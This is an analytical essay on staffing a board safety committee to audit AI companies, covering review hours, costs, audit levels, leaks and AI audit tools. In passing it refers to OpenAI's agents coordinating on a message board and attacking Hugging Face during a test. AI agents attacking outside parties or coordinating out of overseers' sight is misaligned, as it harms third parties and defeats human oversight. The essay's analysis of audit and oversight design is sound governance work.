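The number of staff a committee needs depends mostly on the hours each release takes, which are hard to estimate. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) roughly estimated how many people it takes to audit one AI model or major update. They thought that in early 2024, judging the evidence from a model's tests took fewer than two people for a month. They expected that within one to three years, the same job would take 3 to 20 people for a month if the risks proved serious.

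A month is about 133 hours at 1,600 hours a year, so the 200 hours in the example fit the 2024 estimate. The higher estimates run from 400 to about 2,700 hours per release:

| Hours per release | Staff needed |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 3.9 |
| 2,700 | 21 |

The range is wide because the hours depend on how thorough the committee wants its reviews to be. It could choose a starting figure and have a second reviewer repeat a few reviews. If the second reviewer often finds serious problems that the first missed, the reviews are too short or the reviewers lack the right skills.

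These figures cover only judging the evidence, and collecting it takes many more people. Stein and colleagues estimate that expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, could take 10 to 100 people for a month. Even at the low end, testing 12 releases would occupy ten people all year. A committee would do better to judge tests that others run and repeat a small sample of them.

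The calculation also covers only work already on the list. The message board that OpenAI's agents used before the attack on Hugging Face wouldn't have appeared under releases, risk reports or known incidents. Staff are most likely to find problems like this during the 1,000 hours of standing review. Those hours are also the easiest to cut when a release is due, just as staff losses at inspectors general may reduce optional investigations the most.

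A committee can need more staff to cover the necessary skills than to cover the hours of work. A team of 2.4 people is unlikely to include experts in hacking, biology, model behaviour and how companies make decisions. The committee could hire extra staff or pay specialists by the day.

The cost can be estimated from the budget of AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, set up to promote audits of AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI was seeking $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, 2.4 staff would cost about $1.1 million a year and 21 staff about $10 million. Companies that spend billions of dollars a quarter can easily afford this, even if AI researchers cost more than AVERI expected to pay, but finding the researchers will be harder.

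### What staff need besides numbers

Schuett expects a shortage of people who know both AI and internal auditing, and suggests teaching auditors about AI and teaching AI governance experts to audit. Stein and colleagues found that technical specialists made up 70 to 90 percent of auditing staff at the aviation and medical device regulators they studied. A team of five with a similar mix would have four technical people and one who knew how to plan an audit, interview staff and follow up on findings.

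The committee, not the company's managers, should hire its staff, set their pay and decide their promotions. Borrowing company employees would be quicker, but they would have divided loyalties. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before employees audit controls they recently helped to design. Making borrowed employees wait before returning to the company would also protect their independence, but it would probably deter some good candidates.

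Funding should follow the amount of work. Budget floors tied to a company's headcount would miss growth that comes from AI agents instead of employees. A company could agree in advance to fund as many staff as the staffing formula gives, and the committee could update its list of work every quarter. If the company paid a year ahead into an account its managers couldn't touch, they couldn't immediately cut the committee's budget to punish a critical report. The committee would also need the right to fill its posts, because staff can shrink even when funding holds steady. The Treasury Department's inspector general lost a fifth of the staff on its regular budget while the money barely changed.

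Staff also need access to the right information. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds: (1) policies and organization charts, (2) internal reports, (3) incident records and interviews, and (4) technical material such as logs and code. Briefings from managers tend to convey the first two, but the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face were in the last two. Staff who could talk to employees without a manager's permission might have heard about those signs earlier.

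Schuett adds that internal auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. Because they work inside the company, an employee could tell them about a dangerous capability without making it public, and the auditors could take the report straight to the board.

The committee also needs spare time for emergencies, because backlogs grow quickly when an office is working near capacity. If the committee in the example planned to fill only 80 percent of its hours, it would need 6,750 hours instead of 5,400, and 3.3 staff instead of 2.4. Someone must also be free to start within a day, because even a rapid review can take too long. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that produce limited findings in six to eight weeks, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within a few weeks of the first decision to let the test continue.

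### Proposals for auditing AI companies

Schuett argues for internal audit because outside directors work part-time and depend on executives, who might tell them what they want to hear. A company's chief risk officer would report how large the risks were, and the head of internal audit would tell the board how far to trust that report. When Schuett wrote, no leading AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function, so the argument rests on experience in other industries. Schuett warns that managers may capture the auditors and that audits could delay releases by weeks or months. The risk of capture appears serious, because Abbott and colleagues' survey found that internal audit improved financial reports only where it was both competent and independent.

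Gomez and colleagues work out how such a function might operate. They compare audits of a company's models, of the systems around the models (such as access controls and monitoring) and of its decision-making:

| What auditors examine | Cost | How quickly findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Models | High | Quickly |
| Surrounding systems | Medium | More slowly |
| Decision-making | Low | Slowly |

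A small committee staff might therefore start by reviewing decision-making, but this can be falsely reassuring. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented procedures for handling risks, yet it left a known software flaw unpatched and attackers exploited it. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The British bank Monzo moved in stages from a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024, so a committee does not have to wait for a full team.

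Brundage wants outside organizations to do the auditing. With many co-authors, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of audit:

| Level | Duration | What auditors see | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
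| 2. Moderate | Months or longer | Internal records, past incidents and staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, systems and safety decisions | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections by several teams | Very little, in theory |

They recommend the first level for all developers of advanced AI and the second, as a near-term goal, for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible. A company could meet the White House deadline by hiring an auditor for either three weeks or a year, although only the year-long audit could check much of what the company says.

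Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models. They want each report to list the assumptions behind its conclusions, and the conclusions to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Boards would receive the full reports, and someone working for the board would have to track which conclusions had lapsed, since that is hard to do in a few meetings a year.

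Some proposals would put public authorities in charge of the checks. Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would bring the development of advanced AI under federal oversight. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), it would license independent organizations to judge whether companies' safety policies keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Stein and colleagues, who compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries, go further. They propose that government specialists do the most sensitive work, running in-depth tests of models, while private firms audit security and management under government supervision.

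The researchers estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of government auditors. One of their methods scales up the staff of other regulators in proportion to industry revenue. The FAA had about 29 auditing staff per billion dollars of industry revenue, which gave 600 to 900 people for an AI industry they put at $25 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about $27 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or $107 billion at an annual rate, so the same method would now give about 3,100 people for these two companies. The number of models that need testing has probably not grown that fast. The researchers warn that revenue may not track the need for audits, and a count of tasks is also a better guide for a committee.

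### Whether others already do the work

A company's safety teams know far more about its models than a committee's staff could. Committee staff who repeated the teams' work would waste time and distract people who are already busy. Villagers in Java monitored their road projects less when they expected an official audit. A company's safety staff might also relax if they assumed that the committee would catch mistakes.

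But the safety teams work for managers who also want to release products. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that OpenAI planned to put one executive in charge of both research and safety. That may give safety work more influence on research, but the safety teams' views may then reach the board through someone with other goals. A committee's staff can help even if they know less than the safety teams, by reading the original results, asking why a summary left something out, and checking that the company fixed the problems the teams found.

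Outside evaluators are a more serious alternative. They already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and some have found faults the companies had missed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that on-site inspection is common in nuclear power, drug manufacturing and food hygiene, but METR ran the first such assessment at an AI company only in March 2026. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, writes that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but "do not replace" them.

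The other limitation is power. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) finds that embedded evaluators lack three advantages that bank supervisors have. A bank can't stop paying its supervisors when it dislikes their conclusions. Supervisors can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and both sides know the next step in advance. They can also act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. The paper proposes placing an independently funded team inside each company, which could halt a defined list of actions.

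OpenAI's committee can already stop a release but has no known staff. If it had staff, they could ask evaluators, who have staff but no power to stop a release, to look into a particular worry, and bring the answer to the members before a decision. Good evaluators would also reduce the number of staff the committee needs. If their work cut the committee's review of each release from 200 hours to 100, it would need 1.7 staff instead of 2.4.

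### Leaks

Every extra person with access to confidential material could leak it, by mistake or on purpose, and rivals and foreign governments want the secrets of leading AI companies. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026), OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers in October for a "breach of trust", although the researchers deny leaking.

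A few extra people would add little to the risk if many employees can already see the material. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 employees have access and that each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking something in a year. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63 percent.

With four committee staff, the chance of a leak would be 65 percent. The increase would be larger if only ten employees had access, from about 10 percent to 13 percent. A leak by a committee staff member could also do more damage, because committee staff might see secrets from many teams, while most employees see only their own team's.

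Companies can limit that damage without keeping the staff out. Gomez and colleagues describe tiered access, where only the head of audit sees the most sensitive files, and secure rooms that nobody can take documents out of. OpenAI's outside assessors work in a secure on-site environment. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarize material that is too sensitive to share directly, although staff could miss whatever the summary left out. The staff should at least be able to ask for the original. Otherwise managers could use security as an excuse to withhold awkward evidence from the committee.

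### AI tools

AI could let a small staff check much more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets, and lists ways AI could narrow it. AI agents leave detailed logs, so their work can be easier to audit than a person's. Overseers can also monitor agents continuously, which employees would not accept. More capable systems may also make fewer mistakes, leaving less to find.

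But people will still have to do part of the work. The system in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) gives some auditing tasks to AI agents, uses agents to help people with others, and leaves the rest to people. A committee's staff would still need to interview employees, decide what to look at and take responsibility for a recommendation. If tools made half of a review instant and left the other half unchanged, the review would still take half as long as before.

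The company will use the same kind of tools, often newer versions, to develop models faster. METR's November assessment of Anthropic suggests that this is already happening. The table shows what faster development could mean for the invented committee, assuming that its tools halve the time each review takes and that its members still work 1,500 hours:

| Situation | Hours of review | Staff needed |
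|---|---|---|
| No AI tools | 5,400 | 2.4 |
| AI tools for the committee | 2,700 | 0.8 |
| AI tools, and releases and incidents double | 4,300 | 1.8 |
| AI tools, and releases and incidents triple | 5,900 | 2.8 |

The tools help in every row, but if releases and incidents triple, the committee needs more staff than it did when neither it nor the organization it oversees had the tools.

The committee also has to decide whose AI to use. A model from the company it oversees may share the flaws that the staff are looking for, and the company controls how that model works. A competitor's model would be more independent, but the committee might have to send the competitor confidential data. An openly available model run on the committee's own computers would avoid both problems but might be less capable. Before relying on any model, the staff could plant known faults in a set of logs and count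 how many it finds.
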